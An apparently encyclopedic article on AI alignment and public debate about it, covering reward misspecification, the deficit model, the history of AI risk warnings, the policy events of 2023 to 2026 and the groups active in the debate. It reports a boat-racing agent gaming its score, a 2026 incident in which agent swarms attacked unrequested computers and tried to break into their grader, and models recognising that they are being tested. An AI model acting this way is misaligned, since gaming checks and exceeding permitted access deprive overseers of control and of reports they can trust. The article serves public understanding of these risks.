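# Public understanding of AI alignment and how to prepare for an informed debate

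## What AI alignment is and what an informed debate about it requires

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. The term also refers to research on that problem. Voters, teachers and legislators, most of whom learned of the subject only recently, now have to form views on it because governments are deciding what to require of the companies that build the most capable systems.

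The difficulty begins with how developers build modern AI. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and another programmer can read them to learn what the program will do. A large AI model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers choose a measure of good performance, run the model on a vast number of examples or tasks, and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers in small steps to improve the measure. Nobody writes rules for the resulting behaviour. Researchers can interpret some patterns in the numbers, but they cannot yet use them to predict what a model will do in a new situation. They therefore test the model, but tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try.

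### A stated goal and an intended one

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an episode that shows how training can go wrong even when nothing malfunctions. OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, was using a video game called CoastRunners to try out reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts by trial and error and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. People who play CoastRunners understand it as a boat race that they should finish quickly and ahead of the others. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

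The trained agent instead steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Training raised the score. The score looked like a safe stand-in for what the researchers wanted because, across most ordinary ways of driving, a higher score goes with more of what they wanted. Circling in the lagoon earned a very high score but achieved almost none of what they wanted, and a procedure that searches hard for a high score will tend to find such strategies. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later used the same case to make the more exact point that a reward for intermediate steps, which designers add to make learning easier, can change which strategy is best overall.

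Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies, among them having the agent imitate human players and having people rate its performance. They also considered letting an agent infer a common-sense goal from many similar games, but noted that if leaving the road carries only a small penalty in all those games, the agent may treat it as minor in a setting where it is serious. This illustrates the part of the definition about situations that training did not cover, since behaviour can look right throughout training and go wrong afterwards.

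The boat is an old and very simple example. Anyone watching the screen could see the failure, and nothing was at stake. It shows that a system can be trained to pursue its stated goal without achieving the intended one, but not how often that happens in today's general-purpose models or how much harm would follow. The worry about more capable systems is that people might not notice the difference, or might notice it too late. Researchers call the worst version "loss of control", when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

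### Misuse, bias and unreliability

Much of what people fear or dislike about AI is misuse, bias or unreliability rather than misalignment. Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with an AI system, bias is unfair treatment of some groups, and unreliability is ordinary error. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, classifies the boat race under system safety, with the AI as the cause and the outcome as unintentional. It has separate categories for malicious use and discrimination.

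| Problem | What goes wrong | Example | Where a remedy usually starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The system pursues something its designers and users did not intend | The boat that circles for points | The training goal, testing, and ways to correct or stop the system |
| Misuse | A person does harm with a system that works | A fraudster has a chatbot write scam letters | Access rules, filters, criminal law |
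| Bias | The output treats some groups unfairly | A chatbot asked for fictional characters produces racist stereotypes | Training data, audits, discrimination law |
| Unreliability | The system gets the task wrong | A chatbot cites a nonexistent law in a dispute over a fence | Accuracy tests, human checking |

A debate that treats these problems as one can lead to the wrong remedies, because the remedies differ and can conflict. A model that follows its user's wishes perfectly is more useful to a fraudster, while restricting who may use a model does not correct a wrong goal the model learned in training. Evidence about one problem also does not carry over to another. A falling error rate shows that a system is becoming more reliable, but it gives a legislator little evidence of what the system will pursue when nobody is checking. People also talk past each other. If one speaker says AI risk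 is exaggerated, meaning the risk of human extinction, and another replies by citing fake videos, each could accept the other's point without changing position.

The bias and unreliability examples in the table come from *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a study that presented 960 people in the United States with scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures that show in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect data. A misaligned system whose output looks fine would presumably be even harder to notice, though this is an inference, not a finding of the study.

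The boundaries between these problems are not sharp. Li and colleagues asked eight specialists which failure each of their 24 scenarios illustrated, and then had to reclassify two scenarios and accept a second plausible reading for four more. A model may also be biased because its training rewarded a poor stand-in for fairness, in which case both problems are present. Participants in a debate only need to know which problem they are discussing at a given moment.

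Experts disagree widely about how serious the alignment problem is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment), with Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, who puts it at effectively zero. Field also surveyed 111 people with a background in AI research or engineering and found two clusters of belief, one that sees future AI as a tool people can switch off and one that sees it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. The clusters overlap more than these descriptions suggest. 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only about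 one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to the profession's views.

### The conditions of an informed debate

Since the experts disagree, agreement with experts cannot be the test of whether a debate is informed. A better test looks at what the participants can do. A debate about alignment is informed to the extent that they meet four conditions:

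1. They know the main facts, for instance that developers train models and do not write their behaviour line by line. An organiser can check this with questions that have right answers.
2. They can state the strongest case against their own view, in terms that people who hold it would accept. The check is to ask those people.
3. They know what is uncertain, and can tell a point that nobody has settled from one that they personally have not looked up.
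4. They can tell factual questions from questions of value.

The fourth condition, separating questions of fact from questions of value, takes some practice. Whether operators could always switch off an advanced system that behaved badly is a factual question, though a hard one. How long a society should wait for a useful technology in exchange for a given reduction in risk is a question of value, which no experiment can answer. "Should the government slow AI down?" involves both, and a participant who meets the condition can separate them.

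People can meet all four conditions regardless of how worried they are about AI, and still vote on opposite sides. Unanimous agreement doesn't show that a group has met any of them.

Checking the conditions means distinguishing awareness, attitudes and knowledge, which surveys and newspapers often merge. Awareness is having heard of a subject, an attitude is an opinion on it, and knowledge is the ability to answer factual questions about it. Bauer (2008), in *Survey research and the public understanding of science*, gives typical examples from decades of polling on science. The true-or-false statement "Electrons are smaller than atoms" tests knowledge, while "The benefits of science are greater than any harmful effects", rated on a scale from agreement to disagreement, records an attitude. For alignment, the awareness question would be whether a person has heard the term, and a knowledge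 question might be whether programmers write a chatbot's answers in advance.

People's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for a test. Fonseca and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.47 between self-rated understanding and tested knowledge in a British survey, where 1 would be a perfect match (*People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, 2023). Field's figures on experts' familiarity with alignment concepts are also self-ratings.

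### The deficit model and its critics

The deficit model is the view that public disagreement with experts comes mainly from a lack of information, and that supplying the information will end the disagreement. Critics gave the model its name, and few people have said they hold this view. British scientists and politicians argued over the model for some fifteen years, long before AI became a public issue.

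The usual starting point is the 1985 Bodmer report, *The Public Understanding of Science*, which a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote for the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. The group thought everybody needed some understanding of science, told scientists they had a duty to communicate it, and complained that hostility or indifference to science weakened British industry. Surveys soon seemed to supply the evidence the report lacked. As Jane Gregory recounts on SciDev.Net, over a third of respondents believed that the Sun circles the Earth, and 46 percent did not know whether DNA had to do with stars, rocks, computers or living things. Bauer sums up the outlook of the period as "the more they know, the more they love it".

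Bodmer's group had been more careful than the slogan. They wrote that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus" and promised only better decisions. They also said that nearly all the published surveys of adults had measured attitudes rather than understanding.

The best-known objection comes from a study of how sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, responded to official scientific advice after the authorities restricted their farms because of fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne argued that people take up such advice mainly according to how far they trust the institutions behind it, and that this trust depends on the relationships and identities they feel are at stake. The farmers had grounds for doubt. Even a sceptical review of this line of research, Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking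 in the field*, conceded that the official advice rested on a false model of how radioactive caesium behaves in upland soil. The reviewer also called the results of such studies "hardly surprising", because the researchers interviewed people after a local problem had already arisen. The case shows that distrust of experts is sometimes reasonable, but a single case chosen in this way cannot establish how often it is.

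Another objection comes from survey data. Bauer reports that large surveys show a small positive correlation between knowledge of science and a favourable attitude to it, but that the correlation approaches zero on controversial topics. Opinions also vary more among knowledgeable people than among others.

By the end of the 1990s Britain had been through the cattle disease BSE and disputes over genetically modified crops and the disposal of the Brent Spar oil installation. The science committee of the House of Lords held an inquiry, with Wynne as one of its two specialist advisers, and published "Science and Society" in 2000. Lord Jenkin of Roding, who chaired the inquiry, presented its messages to the House of Lords (2001). The committee found that the public enjoyed popular science and recognised the benefits of technology, but that many people doubted what scientists told them. It called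 for dialogue in place of one-way instruction, and for regulators to work in the open. The fourth condition above draws on the committee's point about values. Experts may treat a public issue as purely scientific. People then object because this shuts out their other concerns, and the experts mistake the objection for hostility to science.

Official opinion changed quickly. The science minister and the director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, called the deficit model "less relevant today" in a foreword to *Science and the Public* (2000), a report by the Trust and the Office of Science and Technology. The government accepted almost all of the committee's 26 recommendations but refused a separate fund to reward scientists for communicating. Bauer finds it ironic that when sponsors of public dialogue wanted to know whether it worked, evaluators went back to the old measures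 of knowledge and attitude.

A large international survey supports part of the model. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, analysed responses from 149,014 people in 144 countries and found that, in every country except Morocco, those who knew more about science viewed it more favourably. The association is weak. After adjustment for income, schooling and other differences, a person one standard deviation higher in science literacy was about 0.16 of a standard deviation more favourable. The survey concerned science in general, not any disputed technology, and it cannot show that knowledge causes favourable views, since people who like science may read more about it. The literacy scale also had only three questions, one of which measured awareness rather than knowledge by asking whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine.

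Information helps less when a subject is contested, and how much it helps depends on what the barrier is. *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust* (2026), a review of vaccination after the pandemic, acknowledges that supplying facts can work when ignorance is the main barrier, but reports that hesitancy often persisted through COVID-19 despite unprecedented access to scientific information. *Beyond deficit and coexistence* (Süerdem, Zdravkov and Ivanov, 2026) reports a compatible result from European survey data from the same period. Knowledge did not consistently protect against mistrust of science, and its effect varied with religiosity and with the values common in a region.

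For AI, it is unclear which way the model predicts that opinion will move. A developer may expect informed people to welcome the technology, while a safety campaigner may expect them to be alarmed. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Field's view is close to the campaigner's. Field reports that the experts least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, including self-preservation. Field concludes that communication should begin by explaining such concepts. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if people who find the danger implausible saw no reason to read about it. The organiser of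 a public debate still has to supply information, because participants cannot meet the four conditions without it, but a shift in their opinions in either direction is not evidence that they have learned anything.

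## How public discussion has developed beside technical work

The history of AI alignment only partly fits the common view that public discussion of AI lags behind the technical work. Prominent scientists warned the public about losing control of machines roughly half a century before anyone worked full-time on preventing it. Since about 2015, research and public attention have mostly grown together. The public has fallen behind mainly in knowing what the research has found.

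### Warnings before there was a field

In May 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk on BBC radio, "Can Digital Computers Think?" He told listeners that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, they ought to feel humbled as a species. In a lecture in Manchester the same year, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage. Nobody had yet coined the phrase "artificial intelligence", and Britain had only a few computers.

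Nine years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener came close to today's definition of alignment. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in Science, he considered machines that act too fast for people to step in before the job is done. Wiener wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the purpose they really desire. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, published a rebuttal in the same journal that year. He argued that a machine has no will and that its results follow from what its programmers put in. The AI practitioners whom Field surveyed are divided in much the same way.

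The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a still better one, and so on. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

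Most people first met the idea in fiction, and those stories have stayed with them. Good advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, the French foreign minister compared the current state of the technology to HAL, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked 5,119 US adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, and 8 percent named robots or science fiction, including *2001*.

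None of these warnings started a research programme. No learning system was yet powerful enough to study, so Turing, Wiener and Good could offer arguments but no experiments.

### A small community on the internet

Sustained work began in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This early work was all theoretical and concerned systems that did not exist. Yudkowsky, who held no academic post, worked out many of the ideas on mailing lists and blogs and, from 2009, on the forum LessWrong. A few academics also contributed. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the example of a machine that is given the goal of making paperclips and turns the Earth into them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case for instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

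In 2008 and 2009, the main American society for AI research convened a panel that reported overall scepticism about runaway self-improvement and large-scale loss of control, though its members agreed that more research would be useful. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which covers thirty years of articles in The New York Times, found two to three times as many optimistic articles on AI as pessimistic ones, and a steep rise in both from 2009. The forum had little research to report, and the public had not heard its arguments.

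### A book, a letter and a growing field

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to general readers and became a bestseller. The entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" the same year. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter signed by thousands of people, including leading AI researchers. The signatories asked for research and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but did not mention extinction. Musk gave 10 million dollars for grants.

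Research grew soon afterwards. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in publications from 2015, while *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016. Press coverage also grew at about the same time. Articles on AI risk made up a low share of The Wall Street Journal before 2016 and have appeared persistently since, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026). The book and the letter came just before both increases and probably contributed to them. However, *AI Safety for Everyone* attributes part of the research growth to the spread of deep learning, the kind of training behind today's models, which would have drawn attention to AI's risks anyway.

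The work also changed, because researchers now had systems to experiment on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed faults that people could study in small systems, such as exploiting a badly chosen reward. OpenAI described the boat race a few months later. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that replaces a hand-written reward with human judgement. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and training rewards the main system for outputs the second model rates highly.

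OpenAI used this method on ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The public clearly lagged behind the research. Millions of people began using a product of alignment work five years after the method was published, and most of them had no reason to know the term "alignment". Policy research lagged too, and in 2020 Juric and colleagues still found a "severe lack of research into concrete policies".

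### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually outnumber and replace them. No laboratory paused its training in response. In May the Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement contained no specific proposal, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it.

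The statement reached politicians quickly. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) find its wording in a speech that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave to the European Parliament that September. They also point to SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have required safety tests of AI models and made companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

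*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of newspaper articles on AI containing words that suggest danger, such as "risk" or "harm", rose from 37.7 percent before ChatGPT's release to 44.8 percent after it. Newspapers also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without specifying them, so readers did not necessarily learn more about what the dangers were.

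Whether the research was ready for a pause is disputed. Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, called for slower development in 2026, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would, in his view, have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He is not a neutral judge, because his company was training such models, but the body of published research was indeed still small. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Papers on the safety of highly capable systems made up 1.5 percent of those accepted in 2023, 4.0 percent in 2024 and 6.4 percent in 2025.

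### The summits and their change of emphasis

Governments took up the subject in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good worked during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) records that Britain and the United States founded the first AI safety institutes that month, and that others, including Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU, pledged to do the same at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul to publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them hold back a model.

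The emphasis then moved to growth. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. Sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain declined, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute days later. India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026.

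The number of safety papers in Silva's count more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while two of the governments that had done most to promote AI safety were playing it down. A summit's agenda therefore doesn't reliably reflect the state of the evidence.

### The book and the statement of 2025

Yudkowsky returned to a mass audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller written with Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, it will pursue goals nobody intended and everyone will die. Much of their argument goes back to the forums of the 2000s, so general readers met it some twenty years after it was first debated.

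A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The demands in the institute's public statements had grown from more research in 2015 to a six-month pause in 2023 and now a ban with no fixed end. The 2025 statement also made public consent a formal condition for going ahead, though its signatories did not say how anyone would establish that consent.

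### The year 2026

In January 2026 the House of Lords debated superintelligence. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, called its advent the most pressing issue facing humanity. Hansard's official record, *AI Systems* (2026), shows that he thanked the campaign group ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. In December 2024 the group had no parliamentary contacts. Within sixteen months, 125 British lawmakers had signed its statement on extinction risk, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment that recommends funding the group. ControlAI also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law.

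By the summer, researchers were describing loss of control as a practical problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It reported that behaviour undermining human control, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, had become a major obstacle to safety testing. Developers were also relying more on AI systems to oversee other AI systems, which makes the oversight hard for people to check. Yet companies could have prevented many recent incidents by applying methods that researchers had already developed.

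What Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident did much to change the debate. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the "grader", the program that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The attempt on the grader resembles the case of the boat that circled for points ten years earlier, except that the boat could not act outside its game. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

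In September the argument reached people who had never followed AI research. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the result as an online panic.

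In an essay published days later, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, and that companies and then governments agree on a slower pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially because Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. On 23 September Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. The British foreign secretary supported them, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or build a new global authority.

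On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill in Washington to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover even systems that only match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November, Anthropic, acting on its own, delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

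### Whether extinction crowded out other concerns

Critics have objected, especially since 2023, that talk of extinction takes attention and money from harms that AI already causes. They say neglected problems include the concentration of power in a few companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Many of the papers tied loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, which outsiders cannot observe, and few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. The reviewers argue that such speculation hinders the regulation of present harms.

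The review fairly warns about the quality of that literature, but it covers only part of the field. Its search, run in September 2024, used phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", so it would have missed experiments described in other words, and it predates the incidents of 2026. The review also credits Vance with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of US policy, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

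Silva supports a similar complaint with counts. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 percent of papers on AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none name Black communities. Some of this is because Silva classed most work on social bias as ethics. But of the 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe racial harm as a safety matter, and that result does not depend on how Silva classed the papers.

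Those who put extinction first reply that it would be incomparably worse than anything else. Silva quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is an argument about priorities. It leaves open whether attention to one risk has in fact displaced attention to others, and most of the evidence suggests that it has not:

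- Ethics papers in Silva's count rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. Their share of all papers went up too, from 4.6 to 6.0 percent.
- In Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased more after ChatGPT's release than articles about long-term ones, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024).
- US states passed 150 laws on AI in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020. The prominent ones that Stanford HAI describes mostly concern present problems such as chatbots that give mental health advice, unlabelled AI images and discrimination. The bills to ban superintelligence have little chance of passing.

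Hoes and Gilardi (2025) also found no such distraction among individual readers in an experiment. When the US government dropped protections against present harms, concern about extinction was not the reason. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden administration order that had included both reporting duties for the most advanced models and initiatives on civil rights and privacy, a setback for people worried about extinction as well as those worried about discrimination.

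The critics have a stronger case about the companies' own rules. Concern about catastrophe shaped the safety frameworks that developers publish, which cover biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The frameworks largely omit discrimination, and most do not require a company to act when a model treats racial groups differently, though Silva names Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions.

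### How far the public lags

The table sets the available series side by side. A dash marks a year without a figure.

| Series | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What it fails to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at ten AI conferences (Silva) | 34 | – | 160 | 580 | 1,282 | – | Company reports, forum posts and other work outside conferences |
| People working on AI safety, full-time equivalents (*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*) | – | about 400 | – | – | about 1,100 | – | Many company staff who work on it part of the time |
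| AI articles with words of danger (*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*) | – | 37.7% (before ChatGPT) | 44.8% (after ChatGPT) | – | – | – | Which danger the article is about |
| US adults who have heard "a lot" about AI (Gottfried and colleagues) | – | 26% | 33% | 40% | 47% | 48% | Knowledge, and any awareness of alignment |
| Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI (Stanford HAI) | – | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | – | What the witnesses said |
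| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries (Stanford HAI) | – | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – | – | Whether the speaker meant risk, jobs or investment |

Two of the series changed their method. The survey question on awareness lost a short preamble in 2026, so that year's figure is not strictly comparable with earlier ones. The estimates of how many people work in the field come from a researcher's posts on LessWrong, and the 2025 post covers more organisations than the 2022 one. The growth rates in the newer post, 21 percent a year for technical staff and about 30 percent for others, imply a 2022 total nearer 570 than 400, so the field has grown, but probably by less than the table suggests.

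The number of witnesses in Congress increased sevenfold between 2022 and 2023, a year before the steepest jump in the number of safety papers. Public attention therefore does not appear to have lagged behind research. Conferences take months to review papers, so some of the research behind that jump dates from 2023, and ChatGPT probably set off both increases. The number of safety papers kept growing, and by 2025 it was eight times its 2023 level, while the number of witnesses was about a fifth lower than in 2023.

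Public attention to AI does not always extend to alignment, however. Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses by twelve subjects, which include energy and national security but not alignment. Most safety papers also don't deal directly with the dangers that alarm the public. Of 2,182 papers, Silva found only 28 that are mainly about controlling uncooperative systems, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The largest group, 761 papers, is about what happens inside a model. Companies and independent groups publish much of their work on control and deception elsewhere, so the true total is higher. Even so, the public debate about loss of control may again be larger than the research on it, as it was in Turing and Wiener's time.

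Concern has probably grown faster than knowledge since 2023. The estimates that caused the panic of September 2026 were not new, but they reached a different audience. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, Musk had put it as high as 20 percent, and the one-sentence statement had been public for three years. Axios points out that inside a laboratory "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside compare it with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane or a drug. People who have heard the figure but don't know how researchers arrive at it have a new reason to worry and little means of judging whether the worry is justified. The number of people in that position is unknown, because none of these series measures what the public knows about alignment.

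## Who takes part in the discussion and what each group wants

Few people can check whether AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, so most have to decide whom to believe. Most of the organised discussion comes from eight kinds of group. The table paraphrases each group's usual message and lists its main audience.

| Group | Examples | Usual message | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
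| Frontier developers | Anthropic, OpenAI | Advanced AI will bring great benefits and serious risks, and careful companies should build it | Customers, investors, governments |
| Research nonprofits | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI | Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe | Researchers, officials |
| Campaigns for a halt or strict limits | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI | Nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions | Legislators, the general public |
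| Polling and policy groups | AI Policy Institute, Fathom | Voters of all parties want safeguards | Legislators, journalists |
| Public-interest institutes | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute | AI already harms people, and a few companies hold too much power | Regulators, civil society |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Governments need their own tests of AI models | Ministers, developers |
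| Political action committees | Leading the Future, Public First | Light national rules (the first) or stronger safeguards (the second) | Voters in chosen districts |
| Online forums | LessWrong, Effective Altruism Forum | No common message | Researchers, donors, interested amateurs |

Course providers such as BlueDot Impact, programmes for journalists and organisers of citizens' assemblies also take part, mostly by helping other people join the discussion.

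### Developers, researchers and governments

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI says it aims to ensure that AI more capable than people benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic describes its aim in similar terms. Both depend on customers and investors. In June 2026, both published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier development. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies also released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public in the same fortnight.

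Research nonprofits study alignment but don't sell AI models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute now argues for an international halt to advanced AI development. Its head, Malo Bourgon, was among the experts who warned Canadian legislators about human extinction, in hearings that ControlAI says it prompted. The Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement of 2023, also addresses national security officials. In 2025 its director, Dan Hendrycks, and two co-authors proposed that rival states deter one another from racing to superintelligence.

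A handful of donors pay for much of this research. FAR.AI, which studies the safety of advanced models, raised over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. Coefficient Giving has also made large grants to the other two nonprofits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $29 million of its $34.3 million to AI projects in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Groups that these donors turn down have few alternatives. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for safety laws, warned that the center would have to close within 30 days because its usual donors had not renewed their support.

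Taxpayers fund the government institutes, which test models and advise ministers. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they lagged behind American ones. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund. Anthropic also backs the fund, so even a government body may share a project with a company whose models it tests.

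The forums have no policy to promote. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit funded by donations, runs LessWrong, and the Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Effective Altruism Forum. People discuss money unusually frankly on these forums. The tally of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants and Green-Lowe's appeal both appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. However, anyone can post, and no editor checks the figures first.

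### Campaigners, pollsters and public-interest institutes

ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour say the group talks only about the risk of extinction because they think a vague dislike of AI leads to half-measures. They put their chance of success at about 10 percent with $50 million a year and about 30 percent with $500 million. In September 2026, more than 70 members of the British parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Alex Sobel's bill for a ban, but the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In the United States, ControlAI is a 501(c)(4), a kind of non-profit that may campaign politically and need not disclose its donors.

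PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, relies largely on volunteers and is best known for street protests. It wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful models. In August 2025 it published an open letter in which 60 British legislators accused Google DeepMind of breaking the safety pledge it made in Seoul.

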